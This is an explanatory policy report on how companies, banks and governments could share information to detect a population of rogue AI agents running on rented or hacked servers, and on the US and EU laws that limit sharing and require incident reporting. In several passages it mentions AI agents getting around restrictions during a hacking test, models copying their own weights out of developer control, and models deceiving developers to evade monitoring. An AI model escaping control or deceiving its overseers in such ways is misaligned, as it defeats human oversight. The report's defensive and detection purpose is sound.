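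STIX has no category that clearly fits a rogue agent. Its 2021 version defines a threat actor as a person, group or organization that appears to have malicious intent. The hosting company could leave the actor out and send only the address and the software, which is enough for a search. But unless someone adds a note that no human seemed to be in charge, recipients will probably assume they are dealing with an ordinary thief.

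The company can send the warning to a few partners, to an industry center or to its national CERT, which can remove the company's name and warn others. Recipients' software can collect the message automatically and search their logs for the suspicious address, but only as far back as they keep those logs. An Amazon cloud account's default command log covers 90 days, so it won't show commands sent from that address four months ago.

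A recipient that finds the address can reply with a "sighting", a STIX entry that records where or when the indicator appeared again, for the sender and other members to see. This reply is as important as the warning for combining signals, because it shows that two institutions hold the same indicator. If the recipient blocks the address without replying, it protects its own network, but the sender does not learn that the problem extends beyond one server.

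### Industry centers since 1998

In May 1998, President Clinton issued a directive encouraging the industries that run essential services to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Private companies own most American banks, power grids and telephone networks, so the government often can't see an attack on them unless the owners report it. The directive largely let each industry design its own center.

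The financial industry opened FS-ISAC, one of the first information sharing and analysis centers, in 1999. It is a nonprofit owned and funded by its members, with higher fees for larger institutions. A bank that sees an attack can report it under its own name or anonymously. Anonymity matters because a bank that admits to a break-in may alarm its customers and attract its regulator's attention. Staff at the center check the report, add what they know from other members and send it out with a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label.

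This arrangement suits attacks that hit one member after another. From September 2012, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic to make them unusable. Banks that had been attacked used FS-ISAC to describe the traffic to those that might be next. A short description was useful to all of them because they ran similar websites and knew what to look for.

A rogue AI population would be harder for an industry center to recognize because it would leave different traces in different industries. FS-ISAC might receive reports of failed identity checks while the center for information technology companies receives reports of hacked servers. The centers can exchange warnings through a national council, but someone would first have to suspect that the two sets of reports were related.

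### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

In 2016, the US government began to distribute warnings automatically and in far greater numbers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). Federal agencies, companies, ISACs, local governments and foreign partners can submit indicators, and CISA passes them on in real time. The department's inspector general, its internal auditor, has reviewed the service repeatedly. The yearly figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), and the totals include some recommended defenses as well as indicators:

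| Year | Participants | Indicators and defenses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The 93% fall in indicators between 2020 and 2022 came largely from losing one source, a federal partner that had been supplying about 9 million items. CISA attributed part of the fall to that partner's decision to stop sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The recovery in 2024 also depended largely on one source, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and contributed 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 2 million.

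Half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, which one partner's departure can't explain. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*, the auditors blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep organizations that supply data. CISA began developing one in September 2024 and hadn't finished it a year later.

Poor quality may have driven some participants away. Defense One (2022) covered an audit that found most of the indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. The auditors attributed this to the system's limited functions, too few staff and outside factors. DHS OIG (2020) had already found that CISA had made limited progress on quality, partly because few participants were submitting anything.

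The participants who remain may be happier with AIS. For the 2025 report, the auditors asked 135 participants for their views and heard from only ten, none of them a federal agency. The private participants they interviewed called AIS useful and effective, though satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. The law behind it was due to expire on September 30, 2025, and as of September 26, CISA's leaders had not approved a plan for what would follow. The agency told the auditors that it did not intend to close the service in the near term and would finish weighing the costs and benefits by June 2026.

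Context would matter even more in a search for rogue agents than it does for ordinary hacking. A company can block a known malicious address without knowing anything else about it. But an address that belongs to a paying customer's server looks harmless until someone explains that it also received stolen files and that its owner never answers messages. If a cloud provider received ten million addresses without that context, it would find many matches but have little reason to investigate any of them.

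### The Conficker Working Group

The closest precedent for a joint response to self-copying software is probably the campaign against Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows computers from November 2008. DHS commissioned a review of the campaign, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The review rests mainly on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who also commented on the draft and helped write the recommendations, so it is partly a self-assessment.

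The Conficker worm used a flaw that Microsoft had patched on October 23, 2008, but many owners had not installed the patch. On November 20, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to enter a monitoring network run by SRI, a research institute, which was only slightly above the background level from older worms. By nine the next morning, the number was 115,000 an hour. SRI estimated that the worm had infected 1 to 1.5 million computers by late December.

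Each day, every computer infected with the worm generated the same list of 250 web domains and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of those domains to send new instructions. But researchers soon worked out the formula that generated the names. They could then produce the lists in advance, register every domain before the author did, and point the domains at their own servers, so that infected computers would contact those servers instead.

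The security company FireEye had tried a similar defense against Srizbi, an earlier network. It held the domain names for about two weeks, but then the cost became too much for one company and the criminals regained control. Against Conficker, researchers at first paid to register names one by one. In late January 2009, Microsoft asked for help from Neustar, which managed one of the domain endings the worm used. Neustar asked ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, to waive its fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed.

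The group's mailing list opened on January 28, 68 days after the worm's release. The following week, its core members agreed on their plan in Atlanta, at a conference on threats to the domain name system. The core members included three companies that managed domain endings, and antivirus companies and academic researchers soon joined. China's registry also agreed to block the names under its control, more readily than the group had feared.

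The members had to decide who would keep the records of infected computers. Some security companies sell clean-up services, so for them the records were a list of potential customers. A criminal could also have used the records to find vulnerable machines. The group chose to store the data at Georgia Tech, a university that did not compete with any of the companies, and set conditions for access.

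The worm's author quickly responded with a new version in late February. From April 1, it would draw on 50,000 domain names a day, spread over more than 100 domain endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to explain the problem to those countries' registries. The great majority cooperated, though some said they needed a court order and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

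Each infected computer would try only 500 of the 50,000 names, so on a given day a name the defenders missed would reach about 1% of the computers. But the new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another, which made the blocking less important. Some members suspected that the long list of names was a decoy to exhaust them.

The group blocked all the names for April 1, and the day passed without incident. A week later, the author used the direct connections to install spam software and fake antivirus programs on computers that had the new version. That was the author's last known action at the time of the review.

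### What the group achieved and failed to do

Nearly everyone interviewed considered the main goal achieved, because the author never gained full control of the infected computers. That judgment is fair for the older versions but weaker for the newer one. In March the group failed to register two or three names, mostly through human error, and nearly a million computers moved to the new version despite the group's efforts. The April update then bypassed the blocked names completely. The review also acknowledges that the author didn't seem to be trying very hard, perhaps because of all the attention.

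Members judged the group's efforts to clean up infected computers much more harshly. More than a year after the worm appeared, at least five million computers still carried it, and one member called the cleanup an "absolute failure". The group knew the infected machines' network addresses, but someone had to tell the internet providers, who then had to reach the owners. Members contacted providers unsystematically, through people they happened to know. National CERTs often coordinate this kind of notification, but Microsoft named none among the contributors when it announced the group in February.

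Information went mostly from the group to governments. Police forces from several countries joined the mailing lists to follow the work, but members received little in return except through personal contacts. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". The government did pay for SRI's research, which supplied much of the early analysis of the worm.

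The group's size also caused problems. At first almost everyone knew everyone else, which made them willing to share sensitive details. But one researcher who might have helped early on said that nobody had invited him or his colleagues. By late March, the main list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some feared that the worm's author was among them. Splitting into smaller teams solved that problem, but the teams didn't always tell one another what they were doing.

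Most members had other jobs and did this work at night and on weekends. Asked what advice they would give themselves a year earlier, they most often said to prepare for a longer effort. Several suggested paying two or three people to handle the daily tasks. Countering a rogue AI population might take even more endurance, since it could change its methods at any hour without waiting for a human author.

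Every copy of Conficker's early versions had to contact domain names from a predictable list, so defenders knew where to watch and what to block. They might not have this advantage against rogue AI agents, because agents that run open weights on hacked machines would have no shared meeting point unless they set one up themselves.

### Police and banks in Britain

Banks have more reason than most companies to be careful about sharing, because their records show how people live and a wrong suspicion can make someone lose their account. Three countries have tried different ways to deal with this problem.

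Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce began as a pilot in 2015. The National Crime Agency hosts it, and more than 40 financial institutions take part alongside several law enforcement bodies. Investigators bring an active case to a group of vetted bank staff, who search their own records for the people and companies involved and report what they find. Other groups write general alerts about new laundering methods for the wider industry.

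By the early 2020s, the agency credited the taskforce with supporting more than 950 investigations, which had contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or freezing of about £86 million. That sum is small compared with the £100 billion or more that the agency thinks criminals may launder through Britain each year, but it understates the taskforce's value, because the taskforce also helped banks identify thousands of suspicious accounts that they had not found alone.

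The method works best when the police already have a named suspect. An investigator who knew of one rogue agent's account could use a group like this to find other accounts that had paid it or shared its details. If nobody yet suspected a rogue population, investigators would have no case to bring to the group.

### Singapore's COSMIC

Banks in Singapore can raise a suspicion themselves through a platform called COSMIC. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, opened it in April 2024 with six large commercial banks. It covers three risks: shell companies, misuse of trade finance, and payments that help countries evade weapons sanctions.

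How much banks may share depends on how suspicious a customer looks. A bank that sees several warning signs can ask another bank about the customer. If the signs are stronger, it can volunteer what it knows to a bank connected to the case. In the most serious cases, it can place the customer on a watchlist that all six banks can read. Sharing was voluntary at first, but the regulator planned to make parts of it compulsory and admit more institutions later.

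These steps handle weak signals better than a system that sends only alarms, because a bank can ask a question before it is ready to accuse anyone. But they still depend on one bank finding enough warning signs alone. If four banks each noticed one minor oddity about the same company, none of them would have reason to start the process. Less is known about COSMIC's results than about its rules, because the cases are confidential.

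### The Dutch banks' joint monitoring company

The Dutch scheme went furthest because it looked for patterns before any bank had a suspicion. Five banks, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and De Volksbank, founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020. Norbert Siegers, who ran the company, explains in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2024) that it was set up to find unusual patterns that no single bank could see.

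Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) outlines a plan for the banks to send encrypted transaction data to TMNL, which would connect the transactions and search for suspicious networks. TMNL would then report each pattern to the banks whose customers appeared in it. The banks would not see one another's data. This centralized design resembles the arrangements that performed best in Project Aurora's tests with invented transactions.

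By July 2022, the company had sent banks about 2,000 alerts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Pilot Information-Sharing Projects to Reduce Fraud*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The banks investigated the alerts themselves. Siegers said that in some cases they filed suspicious activity reports, which led to police investigations. About 2,000 alerts is a modest number for five banks over two years, but without knowing what share proved correct, we can't tell whether the system was selective or missed a lot.

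Privacy organizations objected to the scheme. The Dutch data protection authority and others called it a form of mass surveillance, Nextens reported. A planned Dutch law would have given the banks a firmer legal basis for it, but the European Union was negotiating common rules on money laundering at the same time. Dutch ministers wanted each country to be free to allow wider data sharing. They told parliament that no other EU government had insisted on this (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

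The main difference was whose payments the banks could pool. A Dutch government comparison, Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring*, sets the two versions side by side:

| | Planned Dutch law | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Banks in the Netherlands | Any business in the EU with anti-laundering duties, and public bodies |
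| Whose data they may pool | All customers, except private individuals' payments under €100 | Customers with a higher risk, or about whom the business needs more information to judge the risk |
| What they may pool | Transactions, but not reports of unusual ones | Customer details, owners and transactions, including suspicious ones if the financial intelligence unit agrees |

The EU version is broader in some ways, but it rules out the widest search that the Dutch plan would have allowed. Under the law then in force, TMNL worked with only a subset of the banks' information, according to The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (2024). The planned law would have let it pool nearly all customers' payments. If banks may pool only the customers they already consider risky, they will miss a careful launderer who looks low-risk at every bank. They would also miss a rogue population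 that spread its income over many ordinary-looking accounts. But the privacy objection is serious too, because nearly all the people in the wider pool would have done nothing wrong.

In July 2024, the banks decided to wind down TMNL's operations because its model was incompatible with the new EU rules (O’Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). Those rules would not apply until mid-2027, and the Dutch financial intelligence unit, which receives the banks' reports, thought the decision seemed premature (O’Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments ‘premature’ wind down of TMNL*). TMNL planned to redesign itself for the new rules, according to The Paypers. When the Dutch law finally appeared in October 2025, it no longer included joint monitoring. It kept only the original plan's ban on cash payments of €3,000 or more to traders in goods (Regulation Tomorrow,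 2025, *The Netherlands introduces ban of cash payments of EUR 3000 or more*).

### Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, runs Lantern, a scheme through which different kinds of company exchange signals. The group launched it in 2023 because offenders often meet children on one platform, move the conversation to another and take payment through a third. A company that finds such abuse can share account details, web addresses, keywords, or hashes that identify known images and videos. Recipients must investigate for themselves and may act only if they find a violation of their own rules.

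The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case in which Meta, after a police request, investigated a man who was sharing abuse material and appeared to be arranging payments. Meta passed signals to the other members. Block, which runs Cash App, used them to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases, and Microsoft found several related Xbox accounts. Block's own records would have shown only small transfers between people, which the coalition thinks Block would have struggled to connect to abuse without Meta's explanation.

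By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, three of which were financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals that year. More companies took part than in 2024, but the reported results were mixed. The older results come from Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Companies that reported outcomes | 9 | 21 |
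| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Images, videos and other content removed | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Action against accounts fell by 69% while the number of companies reporting outcomes more than doubled. The figures are minimums because companies report voluntarily, and the coalition cautions that changes from year to year partly reflect how companies count. It also acknowledges that some signals concerned old activity the recipients had already dealt with, and that members have been sharing fewer account details. These made up only 6,941 of the signals in 2025, or 0.7%. A hash can help a company find a copy of a known image, but it provides little information about who else is involved.

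Investigators looking for a rogue population would most need account details, which are also the hardest to share responsibly. Lantern's safeguards include a vetting process, yearly training and an outside human rights review. The review of the financial members stressed that losing a bank account can shut a person out of much of economic life. When a signal concerns an offender who is a minor, members check the evidence with extra care and send the details only to the company directly concerned. A cloud provider with an uncertain suspicion about a customer could likewise ask one payment firm instead of alerting every member.

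Lantern also has the advantage that its members agree child sexual abuse is wrong and already have rules against it. A search for rogue agents would lack this advantage, because a company told that a customer may be an unattended AI agent might find that the customer had broken no rules.

### Speed, free-riding and the overall view

Automation has sped up the distribution of warnings, but the steps before and after it are still slow. CISA can forward an indicator in real time, but that helps little if a participant waits weeks to submit it. In 2025, 22 of Lantern's members worked through its website and only five connected their systems directly to Lantern, so people still did much of the matching. The Conficker group took more than two months to organize, even though many of its members already knew one another. A new group without those contacts would probably take longer.

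Free-riding is a constant risk because the company that shares a warning spends staff time and risks a complaint or a lawsuit, while the recipients get the protection. In both AIS and Lantern, many members received far more than they gave. That isn't always selfish, since a small company may have nothing to report and a new member needs time to set up its systems. But a scheme in which most members wait for others to contribute can collapse when one or two large contributors leave, as AIS nearly did in 2022.

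The schemes differ in how they encourage contributions and in who is able to see the overall pattern:

| Scheme | Why members contribute | Who can see the overall pattern |
|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Shared threats, anonymity and trust among members | The center's analysts, for what banks choose to report |
| AIS | Goodwill | CISA, but mostly without context |
| Conficker group | Urgency and personal ties | Members with access to the shared data, for computers that contacted their servers |
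| British taskforce | Police requests | Investigators, for one case at a time |
| COSMIC | Voluntary at first, with compulsion planned | The regulator, for customers whom banks have flagged |
| TMNL | Supplying data was part of joining | TMNL, for the encrypted payments that five banks supplied |
| Lantern | Members must contribute signals, feedback or outcomes | Nobody routinely, though small groups of investigators compare cases |

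The Conficker group and TMNL came closest to a complete view of what they were looking for, and both did so by pooling data from many sources. The Conficker data revealed little about anyone except that their computer had the worm, so few people objected. Privacy organizations objected strongly to TMNL, whose data described ordinary payments, most of them innocent. Records that could reveal a rogue AI population would be more like TMNL's, because they would describe paying customers whose behavior looks normal.

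None of these schemes routinely combines the records of clouds, payment firms, AI labs and CERTs. Lantern includes both technology companies and payment firms, but at the end of 2025 the cloud and network company Cloudflare had enrolled but was not contributing regularly, and the coalition was still trying to involve more companies that offer AI products. If the hosting company in the earlier example warned its national CERT, and a bank discussed the same customer on a platform like COSMIC, someone could match the two warnings only if they belonged to both groups and had permission to pass the address from one to the other.

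## What the law permits and requires institutions to share

A company that wants to warn others about a suspicious account must first check whether the law allows it. In the United States, that depends on the kind of company, the kind of record and who will receive the record, because Congress has passed separate laws for stored data, bank records and cyber threats. In the European Union, one general law covers nearly any record that could identify a person, and additional rules apply to banks.

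### Three companies and one server

Suppose the dental practice's complaint reaches the cloud provider whose server received the stolen files. The provider finds the customer's name, the card used to pay for the server and steady traffic to an AI lab. It wants to ask the bank that issued the card whether anyone has ever spoken to the customer, and the lab what the server's requests look like. No police force or court is involved yet.

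In the US, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 separates the contents of an account from the records about it. A provider generally can't disclose the contents, such as files and messages on the server, to anyone without the customer's consent. The act does let it give the records, which include the customer's name, address, payment details and login times, to any private party. A cloud provider may therefore send a bank the card details and the server's address if the provider's privacy policy allows it.

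The same act bars the cloud provider from volunteering those records to a US government body, except in a few cases such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. So the provider may give a bank records that it may not give a government CERT, unless another law permits the disclosure.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. The cloud provider would probably rely on its "legitimate interests". The regulation's preamble lists preventing fraud and protecting networks as legitimate interests. The provider would need a genuine reason to share the data, could share only what that reason required, and would have to weigh the reason against the customer's interests. A question about one card would probably pass this test, so for a single question European law leads to much the same result as American law. Sending the bank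 a full customer list probably wouldn't pass. The provider can't share the files on the server on its own initiative, because it holds them on the customer's behalf.

The GDPR protects living people, so a rogue AI has no rights under it. But a cloud provider still has to treat the AI's account details as personal data, because it doesn't know that the customer is an AI, and the name on the account may well belong to a real person, such as a mule or a victim of identity theft.

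### What the bank may answer

An American bank must normally let customers opt out before it shares their details with an outside company. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 makes an exception for preventing fraud, so the bank could tell a cloud provider that a customer's account receives dozens of small payments and that nobody returns the bank's calls.

Federal law forbids the bank from disclosing a suspicious activity report or any information that would show whether it has filed one, and a deliberate breach is a crime. The facts behind a report are not secret, but staff can easily misjudge what they may share. If the cloud provider asks why the bank is already looking at a customer, an honest answer could reveal that a report exists. A cautious bank may therefore tell its staff not to answer outsiders at all.

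The European rule is stricter. Under the EU's anti-money-laundering directive, a bank may not tell outsiders that it has sent a report, or even that it is analyzing, or may analyze, a customer for money laundering. A fraud analyst in Frankfurt who had opened a file on the card could not tell the cloud provider why she was interested in it.

Banks can share information more freely with one another. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 counterterrorism law, lets financial institutions exchange information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Each must first register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that receives suspicious activity reports, and check that the other has registered. Under FinCEN's 2020 guidance, a bank can share information without having traced the money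 to a particular crime.

But only firms that must run an anti-money-laundering program can use section 314(b), so ordinary clouds and AI labs cannot. The EU's coming rules on bank partnerships, which led the Dutch banks to wind down TMNL, also exclude such clouds and labs.

### What the lab may show

The lab's transcripts could settle the question fastest, but they are also the hardest records to share. Whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI labs is unsettled, so a lab's lawyers would probably assume that it does. If it does, a customer's requests count as contents of communications, and the lab could disclose them only with consent or under a narrow exception, such as protecting its own property. In Europe, a lab often handles business customers' requests on their behalf, which restricts it in the same way as the cloud provider.

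The lab can more safely answer questions about records. It could confirm that an account is sending requests from the server's address, say when the account is active, and check whether the payment card matches. That would establish a shared identifier without revealing what the agent wrote. The lab could also read the transcripts itself and close the account under its terms of use, but the cloud and the bank would then learn little about why.

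### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government despite any other law. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. A company that follows the law's terms can't be sued for sharing, as long as anything it sends to the federal government goes through the channel run by DHS.

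The address that received the dental practice's files is clearly an indicator, but the card number used to pay for the server is less clearly one. The act lists several kinds of indicator, such as a method of defeating a security control, and also includes any other attribute of a threat if no other law prohibits disclosing it. A card number would probably have to qualify under that last category, which doesn't override the Stored Communications Act. The cloud provider could give the card number to the bank under either law, but might not be allowed to give it to a government CERT.

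The EU has no close equivalent. NIS2, its 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires member states to ensure that the organizations it covers can voluntarily exchange information about threats. The directive doesn't override the GDPR or protect anyone from lawsuits.

The American act first expired on September 30, 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, and has been on short extensions since the spending law that ended the shutdown revived it that November. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two lapses so far, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) mentions "a handful". The latest extension, in a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On December 8, House lawmakers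 introduced another bill that would fund the government through March 19 and extend the act again (Matishak, 2026).

The Trump administration and industry want a long renewal of CISA 2015. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a push to add ten years through the annual defense bill. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, who insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, Roll Call, 2026). Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State called short renewals "counterproductive" (*Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, The IT Nerd, 2026).

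A lapse in the law would mainly affect warnings to the government and any sharing that depends on protection from lawsuits. Information that companies have already shared would stay protected, and the cloud provider could still give the bank a customer's records, because the Stored Communications Act separately permits it. A company's lawyers may also be reluctant to approve a joint project that takes months to build if the law behind it could expire within weeks.

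### Agreeing on what to do

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Our cloud, bank and lab mostly sell different things, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out servers and sell access to AI models. In a 2014 statement, US competition authorities said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems, and the 2015 act added an explicit exemption. EU law has no such exemption, though sharing facts about one suspicious account would rarely affect competition.

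The American exemption doesn't permit companies to exchange customer lists or organize a boycott. If two cloud providers used private set intersection on their entire customer lists, they would learn only which customers they had in common, but it isn't clear whether a court would treat that as exchanging lists. Comparing only accounts with at least one warning sign would reduce the risk. Each company should also decide for itself whether to suspend a customer, because an agreement not to serve that customer would look much more like a boycott.

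### When there is no criminal

Most of these laws are written as if a person is responsible for the suspicious activity. How well each one covers a rogue AI depends on whether its legal definition describes an action or an actor.

The 2015 act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may harm the security of a computer system or its data without authorization. An AI that breaks into a dental practice's computer meets this definition, just as a human would. But the definition excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. An AI that rents its server, pays on time and writes advertising copy may be no threat under the act, even if nobody is in charge of it. The EU's definition of a cyber threat is wider, covering any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm computer systems, their users or other people, but a paying customer that harms nobody would still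 be hard to fit under that definition.

Money-laundering law is a worse fit. Under the main US statute, a launderer is someone who knows that the money comes from crime. An AI is probably not a person in that sense, and a population that earns its money from legal web work has no criminal proceeds to hide. Section 314(b) requires only a suspicion, so a bank that believes a human is laundering money can consult other banks. If it became convinced that no human was running the account, its legal ground for asking would be weaker, but it could probably still point to the false identity or the mule used for the account, since either suggests fraud.

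Suspicious activity reports pose less of a problem. A bank must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, so it needn't decide who or what is responsible. It normally has 30 days to file after detecting the activity, but it gets another 30 if it can't identify a suspect, such as when no human is responsible.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, covers acts by a model without meaningful human oversight that would be extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). Lawmakers could use the same wording to adapt older laws. In SB 53, however, it applies only to incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

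### Rules that would make clouds identify customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities, but US law places no general duty to do so on cloud providers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. By the end of 2025 the department had not finalized the proposal, and President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders on which it was based.

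Even the proposed rule targeted foreign hackers and rival states, so a population using a stolen American identity could pass as a domestic customer unless the provider checked it carefully. The EU has no general rule for cloud providers either, but NIS2 requires companies that register domain names to collect and verify their customers' details, which could create a useful record if an agent sets up its own website.

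### Duties to report

Other laws require institutions to tell the authorities about certain incidents, whether or not they want to. The table shows the main ones and their status in December 2026:

| Law and status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | A developer of a frontier model discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority |
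| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | A frontier developer has reason to believe that such an incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | A new AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
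| EU NIS2 directive, in force through national laws | A significant incident at a cloud, data center or other covered organization | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report within a month | National CERT or another authority the country chooses |
| US CIRCIA, final rule pending | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
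| US suspicious activity reports, in force | Suspicious transactions that add up to $5,000 | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | FinCEN |

New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's. It also leaves less room to delay, because it starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says a similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

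The fixed reporting deadlines come from the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, although journalists sometimes attribute them to Article 55 itself, as Nolan does. A company that follows the code has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category explicitly includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control, which is the trigger in the table that comes closest to describing the start of a rogue population.

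The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) passed in 2022, but companies don't have to comply until CISA issues the final rule. *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026) lists a missed statutory deadline and a DHS shutdown among the causes of delay. CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1, according to *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (Paubox, 2026). It was still awaiting review there on November 10, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CISA had added details of attackers' techniques, taken from the standard MITRE ATT&CK catalog, to its incident reporting form. Analysts can compare break-ins more easily if victims describe them in the same terms.

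### Rogue populations that nobody would have to report

In California, SB 53 requires a developer to report losing control of a model only if the loss of control kills or injures someone or does more than $1 billion in property damage. New York uses a similar definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A rogue population could copy itself across a thousand rented servers without causing such harm, and its developer might have nothing to report.

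Only one of SB 53's reporting triggers requires no harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face got around their restrictions during a test of hacking, not of deception, so lawyers could disagree about whether this trigger applies. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events", meaning the Hugging Face and DseWiki incidents. He wants lawmakers to expand those laws. OpenAI responded at the time by promising a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents.

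The state laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model like the one that crossed four countries in Palisade's test would need about 617 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than models of that size are normally trained on. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, which such a model would reach at about 62 trillion tokens. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require them to.

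A cloud provider has no duty to report a customer merely because the customer might be an AI. NIS2 requires it to report incidents that seriously disrupt its service or cause considerable damage, and renting servers and paying for them does neither. Under the EU's detailed rules for clouds and some other digital services, a company must treat two or more incidents as one significant incident if they occur within six months, appear to have the same root cause, and together reach the threshold for financial loss. But the company only has to connect its own incidents, so the rule wouldn't link events at two cloud providers.

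### Whether anyone must compare the reports

The reports in the table go to at least six different bodies, more if each European country's authorities are counted separately. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) reports that energy and water companies already complain that one incident can require reports to several US government agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that officials had paid a lot of attention to fitting CIRCIA into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Aligning the deadlines would save companies work, but it wouldn't by itself make anyone compare the reports.

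California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review each developer's report, but it may choose whether to read reports from the public and whether to pass any report to another agency. From 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary. The reporting portal is on the website of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so AI incidents may end up near staff who also handle ordinary hacking, but nothing in SB 53 requires those staff to look for matches between the two. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the choices California makes in implementing the law.

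New York has, almost by accident, a promising arrangement in which one regulator will hold reports from both AI labs and financial firms. The state's AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), which already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. But the RAISE Act's reporting section doesn't require the office to compare the two sets of reports. The office will also have little experience when the law takes effect, since it announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*, 2026).

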